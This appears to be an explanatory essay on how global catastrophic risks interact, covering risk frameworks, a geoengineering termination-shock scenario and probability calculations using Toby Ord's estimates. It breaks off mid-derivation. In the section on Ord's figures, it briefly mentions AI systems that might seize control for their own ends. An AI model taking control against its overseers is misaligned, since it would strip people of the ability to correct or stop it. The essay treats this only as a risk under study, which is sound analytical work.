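# Assessing interacting global catastrophic risks together, and what this does to attention to advanced AI

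## What does it mean to assess global catastrophic risks together?

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of a catastrophic loss of life and well-being worldwide. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity, which today would be more than 800 million people. The risks usually considered include asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, climate change, pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. Advanced AI means AI systems at or beyond the present frontier, including possible future systems that match or exceed humans at most tasks. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) count COVID-19 among the closest events to a global catastrophe in recent history, although it killed well under 1% of the world's population.

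Existential risk, the extreme end of the same range, is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for instance through an irreversible collapse or a permanent worldwide dictatorship. A war that killed a billion people but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, and people now also use it for threats to a struggling industry or a patient's life. Jehn and colleagues recommend "global catastrophic risk" as the name for the field partly because of this wider use.

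A hazard is the event or process that directly sets off harm, such as an eruption, a war or a dangerous AI system. Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard causes. The same eruption would do far more damage to a world that lives from harvest to harvest than to one with two years of grain stored.

Systemic risk is the risk that disruption spreads through a connected system until the whole fails, as when one bank's collapse brings down the others that lent to it. The European Union's AI Act, which sets duties for AI developers, gives the term a different legal meaning. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and could significantly affect the EU market or society at large. A polycrisis is a set of crises that are causally entangled, not just simultaneous, so that together they do more harm than they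 would separately.

### Three activities under one name

Joint assessment means assessing several catastrophic risks together. This loose definition covers three quite different activities, and people who argue about the merits of joint assessment often have different ones in mind. Suppose a deadly new respiratory virus spreads around the world while two nuclear-armed powers are in a military standoff.

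A risk register lists risks separately, with one row for a pandemic and another for great-power war, perhaps with scores for likelihood and impact. The Global Challenges Foundation's report on catastrophic risks has this kind of layout. According to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns*, different specialists contributed to the sections on the stability of the Earth system and on ecological collapse. A register makes risks easy to compare and helps a government notice a hazard it had left out. But it doesn't show how the timing of one risk affects another, so the rows would look the same whether a pandemic began during a standoff between great powers or ten years after it. A compiler can partly fix this by noting features that make a risk more likely to affect others. The review *What could go wrong?* describes a report on escalating hazards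 that draws attention to such features, including the erosion of trust and the capacity to bypass established response mechanisms.

A forecaster can instead combine the same rows into a total. Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophic pandemic and a catastrophic war each have a 1% chance of happening in a given decade. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. This total is useful for deciding how much to spend on the whole class of dangers, but much less useful for understanding how a pandemic and a war might affect each other. If the forecaster already had pandemics in mind when estimating the chance of war, the 1% includes the connection, but readers can't tell how much it contributes. If not, the estimate may be wrong. The total can also leave out combinations of smaller disasters. A pandemic that kills 4% of humanity and a war that kills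 7% would each fall short of the 10% threshold, so a forecaster who counts only catastrophes that reach it alone would exclude both, although together they pass it.

The remaining approach is to study interactions, in which one risk changes the likelihood or severity of another. An analyst would ask how the virus affects the standoff. Leaders and missile crews could fall ill, and each side could suspect the other of having made the pathogen. The analyst would also ask how the standoff affects the epidemic, since hostile governments may withhold virus samples or ban vaccine exports. Some effects could be calming, because a government with full hospitals may put off a war. Of the three approaches, only this one takes the timing of the virus into account. However, an analyst can list every plausible effect of each crisis on the other without establishing which effects are strong, or whether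 the pair deserves more attention than a third hazard that has few interactions.

### From lists of hazards to vulnerable systems

Early researchers in the field assessed nuclear war, dangerous AI and other large hazards separately. Jehn and colleagues see one of the clearest statements of that approach in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives each hazard its own estimate. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, suggest that the habit has old roots in the flood myth, in which one disaster comes from outside and the man who knew which disaster to expect survives. They suggest that this makes a better story than slow processes inside a society's own systems. They also trace the field's early membership to transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to go beyond human limits and feared that uncontrolled AI would destroy both that hope and humanity. In their view,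 this history has left the field with an "arguably" disproportionate focus on AI and biotechnology, though they do not try to measure the imbalance.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) proposes sorting catastrophes by how they would unfold instead of by what starts them. It splits each scenario into three parts. The first is a critical system, defined as any system or process that, if disturbed beyond a certain limit, could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems form a hierarchy, from physical conditions at the bottom, through the workings of cells and bodies, up to ecosystems and human arrangements such as food supply and health care. The second is a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, because a regional crop failure is not a global catastrophe. For example, wind can spread dust, air travel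 can spread viruses, and computer networks can spread worms. The third is the failure to prevent or mitigate the harm, which may lie with individuals, institutions or relations between states.

In one asteroid scenario, for example, nobody can deflect the asteroid (failed mitigation), the impact throws up dust that spreads through the atmosphere (global spread), and the dust blocks sunlight long enough to ruin the food system (critical system). Changing any one of the three would change the outcome.

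Avin and colleagues then placed eight hypothetical scenarios in a grid of critical systems and spread mechanisms, and some very different hazards fell in the same squares. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all dim the sun and cause mass starvation, so a method of producing food without sunlight would help after any of them. Somebody who studied only asteroids might reasonably judge that method a poor investment, but might think otherwise after looking at all three hazards. Avin and colleagues also caution that relevance to several risks does not by itself give an intervention higher priority, because priority also depends on probability, effectiveness and cost. Later enthusiasts for this kind of reasoning sometimes leave out that caution.

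The grid covers only the first two parts. Adding the third would have required splitting each scenario into much finer ones. For example, a pandemic that begins because a government underfunded veterinary surveillance calls for different policies from one that begins with a laboratory leak, even though both pathogens may attack the same organs and spread on the same flights. The grid includes AI as a weapon but has no separate scenario for accidents with advanced AI, which Avin and colleagues mention in their introduction.

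Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, pressed further on the human side. Their complaint was that researchers had concentrated on hazards big enough to finish humanity in one blow, and had neglected slower and duller routes to the same end. Borrowing from disaster studies, they wrote existential risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

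Exposure here means the contact between the hazard and the weakness. An earthquake endangers a city only if its buildings can collapse (vulnerability) and the city is in an earthquake zone (exposure). None of the three factors has an agreed unit, so the formula works better as a reminder of what contributes to risk than as a calculation. It implies that halving the vulnerability does as much good as halving the hazard, and reducing vulnerability is sometimes much easier.

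Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by the part people play in them. Some come with being human, such as the need for a steady supply of food. Others exist because nobody has acted, such as the lack of defences against asteroids, or because people have acted carelessly, as when farmers across the world depend on the same few uniform crops. Governments maintain a few on purpose. For example, a state that keeps its nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning accepts a higher chance of accidental war in exchange for a stronger deterrent. Law and regulation can do little about the first kind of vulnerability, but quite a lot about the other three.

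Their discussion of AI anticipates much of the later disagreement. They accept that dealing with superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than any human, is crucial, but argue that focusing on it exclusively misses other routes to catastrophe. In their example, AI-assisted surveillance might help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also help a totalitarian regime find its opponents, or reveal the hidden weapons that a nuclear power relies on to deter attack. They also concede that a few hazards are so enormous that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter, and that people can only confront these hazards directly. Their examples are exotic, such as a physics experiment that makes this region of space uninhabitable. If a superintelligent AI hostile or indifferent to humans is one of these hazards, stronger food systems and better institutions would do little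 once it existed, but otherwise they might help a great deal.

Later researchers have extended the argument from individual weaknesses to the connected world as a whole. Trade, finance, food supply and communications now form something close to a single system, and almost any global catastrophe would reach people through it. Feedback within that system can turn a small disturbance into a large one. In a chapter of Beard and Hobson's anthology, Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole map active volcanoes against the places where vital infrastructure is concentrated. They argue that a fairly modest eruption in the wrong spot could do harm on a global scale. Such an eruption would not appear near the top of a list that ranks volcanoes by explosive force. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, among others, drew conclusions about the field itself, calling for more complex risk assessment and more democratic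 ways of doing it.

### What the field studies, and what it leaves to others

Jehn and colleagues tried to measure how far all this had changed the research. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents containing either "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They linked documents that cited the same works (bibliographic coupling). They then discarded those with too few links or no bearing on the subject, which left 1,105 in ten clusters. The clusters include AI, climate change, pandemics, governance, and global resilience and food security. Output grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

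AI is the dominant topic, accounting for around a quarter of the publications in a typical year, and researchers in essentially all the other clusters discuss it at least in part. Its real share is probably higher, since much technical work on AI risk appears on online forums that OpenAlex does not index. Nuclear war has no cluster, and the search found no document that explicitly examined great-power conflict as a global catastrophic risk.

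Those figures count only work that uses the field's vocabulary, so they don't measure the world's attention. Scholars had studied nuclear war for decades before anyone coined that vocabulary, and most of them have never needed it. The results also depend on where one looks. Jehn and colleagues cite a study of the United Nations digital library by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who found that 69% of the mentions of existential hazards there concerned nuclear war. The bibliometric study does show a gap between communities. Researchers who use the language of global catastrophe write a great deal about AI, while many of those who know most about nuclear war or collapsing ecosystems publish elsewhere. Jehn and colleagues want more work on the neglected subjects and closer ties between the clusters, but they say explicitly that they are not asking for less research on AI.

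Others doubt that both wishes can be met so easily. Supporters of joint assessment say it helps people decide where effort should go, because it reveals shared weaknesses and dangerous combinations that specialists miss when they study one hazard at a time. Critics say it hides how far advanced AI differs from the other risks, and so reduces the attention that AI needs.

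## How can one catastrophe make another more or less likely?

Whether joint assessment uncovers dangerous combinations depends on how catastrophic risks are connected. Two risks can be connected in at least six ways, and several of these can apply at once.

### Six relations between risks

Two risks can have a common cause. When loggers and farmers clear tropical forest, they add carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and bring people into closer contact with animals that carry unfamiliar viruses. The clearing would therefore raise the risks from both climate change and pandemics even if warming had no effect on disease. Protecting the forest would help with both risks, whereas replacing coal plants with wind farms would help only with the climate.

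One catastrophe can also trigger another. In a nuclear war, burning cities could send soot into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot could stay there for years, dimming the sun and shortening growing seasons, and famine would follow in countries that no bomb had hit. In 2022, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and others used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The cooling and crop losses depend on how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise, which scientists still argue about. The death tolls also depend on assumptions about behaviour. Xia and her colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, and fewer people would die if some kept trading.

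A catastrophe can leave people less able to cope with the next one without making it more likely. Liu and Renn (2025), in *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk*, point out that COVID-19 caused severe economic downturns and strained relations between countries, as well as illness. If a huge volcanic eruption had ruined harvests in 2021, governments would have had to buy and share out grain with less money and less goodwill than two years earlier.

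Some risks are latent, meaning that people create them now but they become active only in certain future conditions, such as after another catastrophe. For example, industrial societies have used up most of the fossil fuel that is easy to reach. A society with deep mines and offshore rigs can manage without it, but survivors of a global collapse who had lost that machinery might not be able to industrialise again. This is speculative, since they might be able to use charcoal, water power and scrap metal instead.

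A remedy for one risk can make another worse. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, give the example of nuclear electricity, which reduces greenhouse gas emissions but can help nuclear weapons spread. This problem varies a lot by country, because another power station adds little to the spread of nuclear weapons if the country already has them.

Finally, one catastrophe can prevent or soften another. Baum and colleagues note that if a nuclear winter came during a period of intense global warming, the average temperature would be more moderate than after either alone. The benefit would be limited, because the soot would block light that crops need, and it would clear within years while much of the carbon dioxide remained. Still, an analyst who only looks for ways risks make each other worse will overestimate the total risk.

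### From hazard to catastrophe

Constantin Arnscheidt and others (2025) look beyond pairs of risks and offer a framework for how a connected world turns hazards into catastrophes. The framework's four parts are hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk.

Many of the hazards that most worry researchers, including nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI, come from inside human society, unlike an asteroid. This is partly because a few actors gain profit or power from creating them. Nine states own all the nuclear weapons, and 78 corporate and state producers of fossil fuels account for more than 70% of all the carbon dioxide emitted so far. It is also because these actors have incentives that make creating the hazard look sensible. A government may keep a nuclear arsenal because its rivals have one, even if every government would be safer without them.

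Arnscheidt and others point to three trends that affect vulnerability. The world has become more connected, with the number of air passengers rising from 2 billion a year in 2000 to 4 billion in 2019. It has also become more uniform, with much of humanity's food coming from a small number of grain species, companies and countries. And people increasingly depend on technology that no single person fully understands. These trends have benefits. Connection, for example, protects people against small shocks, because a region with a bad harvest can import food. The drawback comes with large shocks, which Arnscheidt and others illustrate with a borrowed image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes any one of them much less likely to fall, but it also means that if they do fall, they all fall at once.

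Amplification occurs when a hazard that has already occurred leads to harm much larger than its direct impact. In March 2021 a single container ship, the *Ever Given*, ran aground in the Suez Canal and cost the world billions of dollars in lost trade. People's reactions can amplify a hazard too. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own citizens, and prices then usually rise further.

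Amplification is also why Mani, Tzachor and Cole worry about moderate eruptions near vital infrastructure such as shipping lanes and undersea cables. In 2021 they identified seven of these "pinch points" and compared two past eruptions. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was about a hundred times as large as the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, but the Icelandic eruption did far more economic damage because its ash grounded flights across Europe. This is good evidence that location can matter more than size, but weaker evidence that a moderate eruption could cause a global catastrophe. Neither eruption came anywhere near killing a tenth of humanity, and the steps from a closed shipping lane to mass starvation are still conjecture.

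Arnscheidt and others think latent risk matters most after a collapse. Without industrial farming, the population would shrink and might split into isolated groups. A group that became too small to cooperate effectively could then die out, long after the original hazard had passed. So a catastrophe could eventually lead to human extinction without making the whole Earth uninhabitable.

Arnscheidt and others illustrate amplification with a ball in a valley. The ball is the present state of the world. Small shocks push it up the side, and it rolls back down. A large enough hazard pushes it over the ridge, and it then rolls without further pushing into another valley, which stands for a global catastrophe. The roll down the far side is amplification. Vulnerability affects how shallow the first valley is, how steep the far slope is, and how bad life is in the second valley. One disaster can also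 increase vulnerability to another. A pandemic that empties government budgets, for example, makes the first valley shallower, so a smaller volcanic eruption is enough to push the ball over the ridge.

They call this picture vastly oversimplified, because there are many possible catastrophes and many routes to them, and a shock can do disproportionate damage without crossing any ridge. They also warn that the framework as a whole is not a complete causal model. Treating the world as one system can hide who creates which risk and who could stop creating it. They concede that the framework still handles poorly hazards that interact, trigger each other or develop slowly, and for those they recommend models that follow a crisis from one system into the next.

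### Slow stresses, sudden triggers

Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015) had already proposed a model of this kind in *Synchronous failure*, to explain why several global crises broke out together in 2008 and 2009. They thought the crises had shared causes, whereas commentators often describe such events as a "perfect storm", which suggests coincidence. The causes they proposed were an economy that had grown very large relative to the Earth's resources, ever denser connections and declining diversity. They describe three processes by which these conditions produce a crisis.

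The process they call "long fuse big bang" is a slow build-up of stress followed by an abrupt change. It can be put as a ratio, in which a system overloads when

stress ÷ coping capacity > 1

A society can therefore reach the limit without any increase in stress. If its stress is 60 and its capacity is 100, on an invented scale, the ratio is 0.6. A disaster that halves its capacity raises the ratio to 1.2, and the society overloads under stress it used to bear. Neither quantity has agreed units, so the ratio is more useful for thinking than for prediction.

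"Simultaneous stresses" act on the same system together, and their effect depends on how they combine. A malaria outbreak needs both the parasite and the mosquitoes that carry it, so removing either prevents the outbreak. In other cases, each stress could overload the system alone. Either a drought or a war could empty a country's granaries, so dealing with only one leaves the country exposed to the other. Homer-Dixon and colleagues insist that researchers must investigate which pattern applies, a step missing from many alarming lists of global stresses.

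In a "ramifying cascade", a sudden failure in one part of a tightly connected network spreads to neighbouring parts and then further. The main illustration combines all three processes. Before 2008, risky lending built up in the financial system while demand for oil grew faster than supply could easily follow. Oil rose from $90 a barrel in January 2008 to nearly $150 in June. Petrol in the United States passed $4 a gallon, and people with long commutes and fragile finances could no longer afford to live in the distant suburbs where much of the housing boom had happened. On this account, their mortgage defaults helped to set off the banking crisis, which then stopped trade around the world. Oil fell below $50 by the end of the year.

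The price movements are documented, but petrol's causal role is less certain. Homer-Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on what triggered the crash, and they fitted their model to a crisis whose outcome they already knew. They also answer the objection that the model is too pessimistic because crises often lead people to innovate. They accept that crises can do this, but think humanity is in a race between its problems and its ability to solve them. They add that earlier societies could get help from regions a crisis had not touched, while a tightly connected world may have no such regions.

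In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) developed these ideas into a simpler model of stresses, triggers and crises. Stresses are slow processes, such as climate change or growing inequality, that make a system less stable over years or decades. Triggers are fast events, such as a bankruptcy or an uprising, that push the weakened system out of its usual state. The crisis is the volatile and harmful period that follows, before the system settles. The distinction is useful because people tend to blame the trigger. During Canada's record 2023 wildfire season, several politicians blamed lightning and careless campers and would not discuss the warming that had dried out the forests.

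In this model, crises in different systems can become linked in three ways. Common stresses are slow processes that each weaken several systems at once. Domino effects occur when a crisis in one system sets off a crisis in another. Feedbacks between systems occur when each crisis makes the other worse, as when hunger leads to unrest and the unrest keeps farmers from planting. The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) shows how to draw domino effects along a timeline and feedbacks as loops.

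An arrow between two crises is easier to draw than to prove. Scientists have good evidence for some of the arrows in the published diagrams, such as those for the causes of the COVID-19 pandemic. Others, like the path from extreme weather through mass migration to violent conflict, are more speculative. The diagrams also show only feedbacks that make things worse, leaving out cases where one crisis reduces another or where people intervene successfully.

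Lawrence and colleagues and Homer-Dixon and colleagues explain sequence and timing better than Arnscheidt and others do, and their models can use evidence from past crises. But those crises were all far smaller than the death of a tenth of humanity, and a process that turned a housing slump into a recession may not work the same way at a hundred times the scale. Arnscheidt and others consider the worst outcomes and include risks that appear only after a collapse, though they say less about how a particular crisis would unfold.

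### A collapse that interrupts solar geoengineering

Baum and colleagues worked through one combination in much more detail. Suppose governments fail to cut emissions and turn to stratospheric aerosol injection, a form of solar geoengineering in which aircraft or other equipment release tiny particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The method is attractive because it is fast and cheap. The estimates they cite suggest the world could deploy it within roughly ten years, for as little as several billion dollars a year. But it only masks the warming. Carbon dioxide keeps building up as long as people emit it, and the particles drop out of the stratosphere within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them.

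If the injections stop, the hidden warming arrives quickly, which researchers call termination shock. Climate simulations show temperatures rising by around 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when the paper appeared, until they approach the level they would have reached without geoengineering. This is the best-supported link in the chain, because it follows from fairly well-understood physics. But the observations behind it come mostly from volcanic eruptions, which release one pulse of particles instead of a steady supply. The simulations also assume that emissions stay high, and a world that had cut its emissions would have less hidden warming to release.

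The next link is an interruption of the injections. Everybody would have a strong reason to keep them going, so Baum and colleagues think a broad international coalition would stop only after an enormous disaster. They judge that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have been enough, because each left major industrial countries such as the United States with plenty of technical capacity. It would take something like a much deadlier pandemic or a large nuclear war. If a single country ran the programme, a local disaster or a change of government could stop it, but other countries could then take over and phase it out slowly. These judgements are sensible, but they concern institutions that do not exist yet and are not based on a model.

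The final link, from rapid warming to the fate of the survivors, is the most speculative. Baum and colleagues imagine that a pandemic has killed a large part of humanity and ended trade between regions. People in isolated farming communities run out of fertiliser and fuel and go back to manual labour. They could probably manage this, as most farmers in history did. Then temperatures begin to climb by several degrees a decade. A few very hot days at the wrong moment can destroy a harvest, and every few years a region may need a different crop, which the farmers may not have. They could store food in good years for bad ones, and they might adapt and eventually rebuild, or they might starve. Baum and colleagues do not rule out human extinction, but they say there is almost no understanding of how a society that had already collapsed would cope.

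If the first disaster were a nuclear war, soot from burning cities would cool the planet, perhaps severely. Temperatures would then rise steeply as the soot and the leftover particles cleared together. One catastrophe would partly offset the other for a few years, but survivors would have to adapt first to the cooling and then to the warming. Baum and colleagues did not model this case and left the details to future climate research.

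Others think the danger is easier to manage. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that a short break in the injections would do little harm, and that countries could protect themselves by keeping spare equipment in several places. It would take an unusual disaster to stop everyone from flying aircraft or launching balloons for many months and still leave survivors whose fate depended on the warming. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, a more recent paper on solar geoengineering, still treats it as open to debate how serious termination shock would be and how well it could be managed.

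Even so, the scenario changes how one should judge geoengineering. As Baum explained in Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, whether it is a good idea depends partly on how likely some other catastrophe is. The paper's decision rule compares the chance of permanently losing advanced civilisation with and without geoengineering. It treats two chances as close to zero: that uninterrupted geoengineering causes such a loss, and that the injections stop without a collapse. The comparison then comes down to this:

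Benefit of geoengineering ≈ P(R) × P(L given R) − P(D) × [P(L given D) − P(L given C)]

L is the permanent loss of advanced civilisation. R is ordinary climate change, with no geoengineering and no other catastrophe. D is a collapse that interrupts geoengineering, and C is the same collapse in a world that never used it, so D and C are equally likely. The term before the minus sign is the loss geoengineering prevents, and the term after it is the loss geoengineering adds by making a collapse harder to survive. If the result is positive, the rule favours using geoengineering.

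Whether geoengineering does more good than harm can depend on how likely a large enough collapse is. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that ordinary climate change has a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation for good, and that a collapse has a 5% chance of doing so without geoengineering and 10% with it. If the chance of a large enough collapse is 10%, the net benefit of geoengineering is 0.9 × 0.001 − 0.1 × 0.05, or −0.0041, so it does more harm than good. If the chance is only 1%, the net benefit is 0.99 × 0.001 − 0.01 × 0.05, or about +0.0005, so it does more good than harm. The climate is the same in both cases, so a climate scientist who left pandemics and nuclear war to other specialists could not tell which case applied.

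Baum and colleagues think it quite plausible that climate change alone is unlikely to end civilisation. If so, even a fairly small chance of collapse from another cause could make geoengineering the riskier choice. They suggest that it might be right not even to develop the technology, because people suffering from severe warming would be tempted to use it. This conclusion depends heavily on counting only permanent losses, so that millions of deaths from heat and hunger count for nothing if civilisation eventually recovers. The calculation also assumes that geoengineering doesn't change the chance of a collapse. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a cooler world might also be more peaceful or better able to withstand pandemics, in which case geoengineering could reduce the overall risk.

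Some precautions make sense whatever the result of the comparison. Governments could spread the equipment and skills across many regions so that no single disaster would stop the injections. They could also cool the planet less, so that less warming would follow if the injections did stop. Cutting emissions would help most directly because it would reduce both the warming people would face without geoengineering and the warming that would follow an interruption.

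## How do interactions change the size and ranking of risks?

In the geoengineering example, a single interaction reversed the verdict on a policy. Interactions can also change the total risk from a set of hazards and the ranking of those hazards. The size of these changes depends on the numbers, and the easiest case to calculate is one with no interactions.

### Independent risks

Suppose several catastrophes are independent, so that none makes another more or less likely. Humanity gets through the century only if it escapes every one of them, and the chance of that is the product of the separate chances of escape. If p_i is the probability of catastrophe i, and Π means "multiply over all the risks", then:

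Total risk = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) gives well-known estimates that can be put into this formula. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (roughly, AI that does not act on human values), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. These are one person's judgements and several years old, so they only illustrate the arithmetic. The combined risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.967 × 0.999 × 0.999, or about 13.2%. It would be 3.5% without AI, 10.2% without engineered pandemics, and 13.1% without nuclear war.

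Most of the total therefore comes from one figure, and an error in that figure affects the total more than errors in the other three. Ord noted that the total is very sensitive to the few largest risks, which are also among the least well understood, and warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the risk from AI were a third of his estimate and the risk from engineered pandemics were three times his estimate, AI would be at 3.3% and pandemics at 10%, which would reverse their order. Nuclear war could not overtake AI this way, because three times its figure is only 0.3%.

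The online essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether even a factor of three is cautious enough. It also notes that Ord never says exactly what his AI figure covers. The figure may include only systems that seize control for their own ends, or also people who use obedient systems to seize power. If it includes only such systems, the total risk from AI would be higher. Ord's other entries include 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made risks, and he estimated the total existential risk at 1 in 6.

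### Correlated risks

Two risks can keep the same individual probabilities and still differ greatly in how often they occur together. For any pair, the chance of at least one is the sum of the two probabilities minus the chance of both. If each has a 10% chance, the possibilities look like this:

| Relation between the two risks | At least one occurs | Both occur |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 20% | 0% |
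| Independent | 19% | 1% |
| If one occurs, the other has a 40% chance | 16% | 4% |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 10% |

Correlation makes it less likely that anything goes wrong because it bunches catastrophes together. The average number of catastrophes is 0.2 in every row, but correlation produces more centuries with two catastrophes and more with none.

Correlation between two disasters can lower or raise the risk of a global catastrophe. If either disaster alone would cause human extinction, the risk of extinction is the chance that at least one occurs, and correlation lowers that chance. Correlation raises the risk when two smaller disasters would amount to a global catastrophe only in combination. If each has a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of a global catastrophe is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

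Risk analysts often don't know how two risks are related, but they can still calculate limits on the combined probability. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) reviews methods for doing this. If each risk's probability is fixed, the chance of at least one occurring can't be lower than the largest single probability or higher than the sum of them all. For Ord's four figures, that means between 10% and 13.5%. So if his individual estimates are right, no pattern of correlation could change the total much, and AI would still account for most of it.

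### When one risk raises another

Correlation of this sort takes the individual probabilities as given, but a causal interaction helps to determine them. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the chance of a great-power war this century is 20%, and that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is 18% if the war happens and 8% if it doesn't. The overall chance of the AI catastrophe is then:

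0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 8% = 10%

If governments could rule out the war, the risk from AI would fall by 2 percentage points, to 8%. That reduction is twenty times the 0.1 point that Ord attributes to nuclear war directly. Including this assumed effect on AI raises the risk from nuclear war from a hundredth of the AI risk to about a fifth, well ahead of climate change and not far behind engineered pandemics.

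Ord uses the term "risk factor" for a condition that raises existential risk mainly by making other catastrophes more likely. McAleese (2022) suggests in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that war could do this by destroying the cooperation that governments and AI companies need to develop AI carefully, and by driving countries to compete over it. McAleese thinks that bad relations between major powers might have some of the same effects without any fighting.

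Even on these numbers, though, making AI safe would lower AI risk far more than preventing war would, since it would remove all 10 points. Preventing war would have to be much easier to be the better investment. Halving the chance of war, from 20% to 10%, would lower AI risk by 1 point, as would cutting AI risk by a tenth both with and without a war.

These contributions overlap, so adding them overstates the total. AI accounts for 10 points of the catastrophe and war for 2, but the total is 10, not 12, because the 2 points are included in both counts. Either preventing the war or making AI safe would remove them. Similarly, if a house fire needs both a faulty heater and a pile of newspapers, removing either would prevent it, so each accounts for the whole fire. A pie chart of existential risk with separate slices for AI and war would have to divide the shared part arbitrarily.

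The overall figure of 10% already includes the effect of war. An analyst who took a 10% estimate for AI and added 2 points because war might make things worse would count the war twice. Finding an interaction often changes the explanation of a risk, and therefore the options for reducing it, without making the risk larger.

The comparison also assumes that war causes the gap between 18% and 8%. Suppose instead that mistrust between governments makes both war and reckless AI development more likely. AI catastrophes would then be more common in centuries with wars, but a treaty that stopped the fighting and left the mistrust might hardly change the risk from AI. A forecaster asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe "given a war" may include the effect of mistrust without noticing.

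### The value of lowering one risk

For independent risks, the benefit of a small improvement is easy to derive. Let R be the chance of escaping all the other catastrophes, that is, the product of (1 − p_j) over every risk j except the one in question, i. Humanity's chance of escaping everything is (1 − p_i) × R. If somebody lowers p_i by a small amount δ, this rises to (1 − p_i + δ) × R, so the gain is:

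δ × R, or δ · Π(1 − p_j) over the other risks

With Ord's four risk estimates, cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.96 points, and cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by one point lowers it by 0.90. Both reductions are slightly less than a full point because in some futures people prevent one catastrophe and another happens anyway.

Reducing one independent risk therefore makes reducing another more effective at lowering total risk. If AI developers eliminated the risk from AI, a one-point cut in pandemic risk would lower the total by almost a full point instead of 0.90, because more of the people saved from the pandemic would survive the other risks.

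In the war example, by contrast, safer AI would make preventing war less important for reducing AI risk, although peace would remain valuable for many other reasons. If AI developers halved the risk from AI, to 9% with a war and 4% without one, preventing the war would remove only 1 percentage point of AI risk instead of 2. So whether success against one danger makes work on another more or less valuable depends on how the two are connected.

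Under the formula, reducing the larger risk also helps slightly more than a reduction of the same size in the smaller one, which people tend to miss. Adam Elga and two colleagues give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%. Raising the 40% to 80% is a much larger increase, but makes it only 3.2%.

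In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked people in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks. The 2,072 people in the final sample saw how likely each disaster was and how much the whole budget would reduce that likelihood. They sensibly put more money into risks that were cheap to reduce, but they divided the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. In one version of the task, Elga and colleagues also told them how many times higher the whole budget would make the chance of avoiding each disaster, but their choices were no better.

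The researchers drew the chances of survival from between 1% and 99%, so many of the imaginary disasters were far more likely than most real estimates of existential risk. In an online discussion of the paper, Elga agreed that the effect is modest when humanity has a better than 90% chance of surviving each risk, and noted that Ord had made a similar point in an appendix. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, a small cut in the larger risk does 10% more good than an equal cut in the smaller one. If they are 80% and 99%, it does about 24% more. The researchers also assumed that the last dollar spent on a risk achieves as much as the first. In practice, the first few projects to reduce a risk are often the most effective, which is a good reason to divide money among several risks.

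For risks as small as Ord's, how much a budget can reduce each risk matters more than this effect. If a budget could cut the risk from engineered pandemics by 2 percentage points or the risk from AI by 1.8, then by the formula the pandemic work would lower the total risk by 1.80 points and the AI work by 1.74. The pandemic work would be the better choice even though Ord rated AI three times as dangerous.

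### High background risk

The factor R makes little difference within one century, but it can make a large difference over many. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this to argue that people who believe existential risk is very high should, in most cases, place less value on reducing it.

*High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model from Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which equals 4 centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century and 999 if it is 0.1%.

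Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries unchanged. This raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which covers the present century and everything after it. Multiplying the two gives:

Gain = f × r × v/r = f × v

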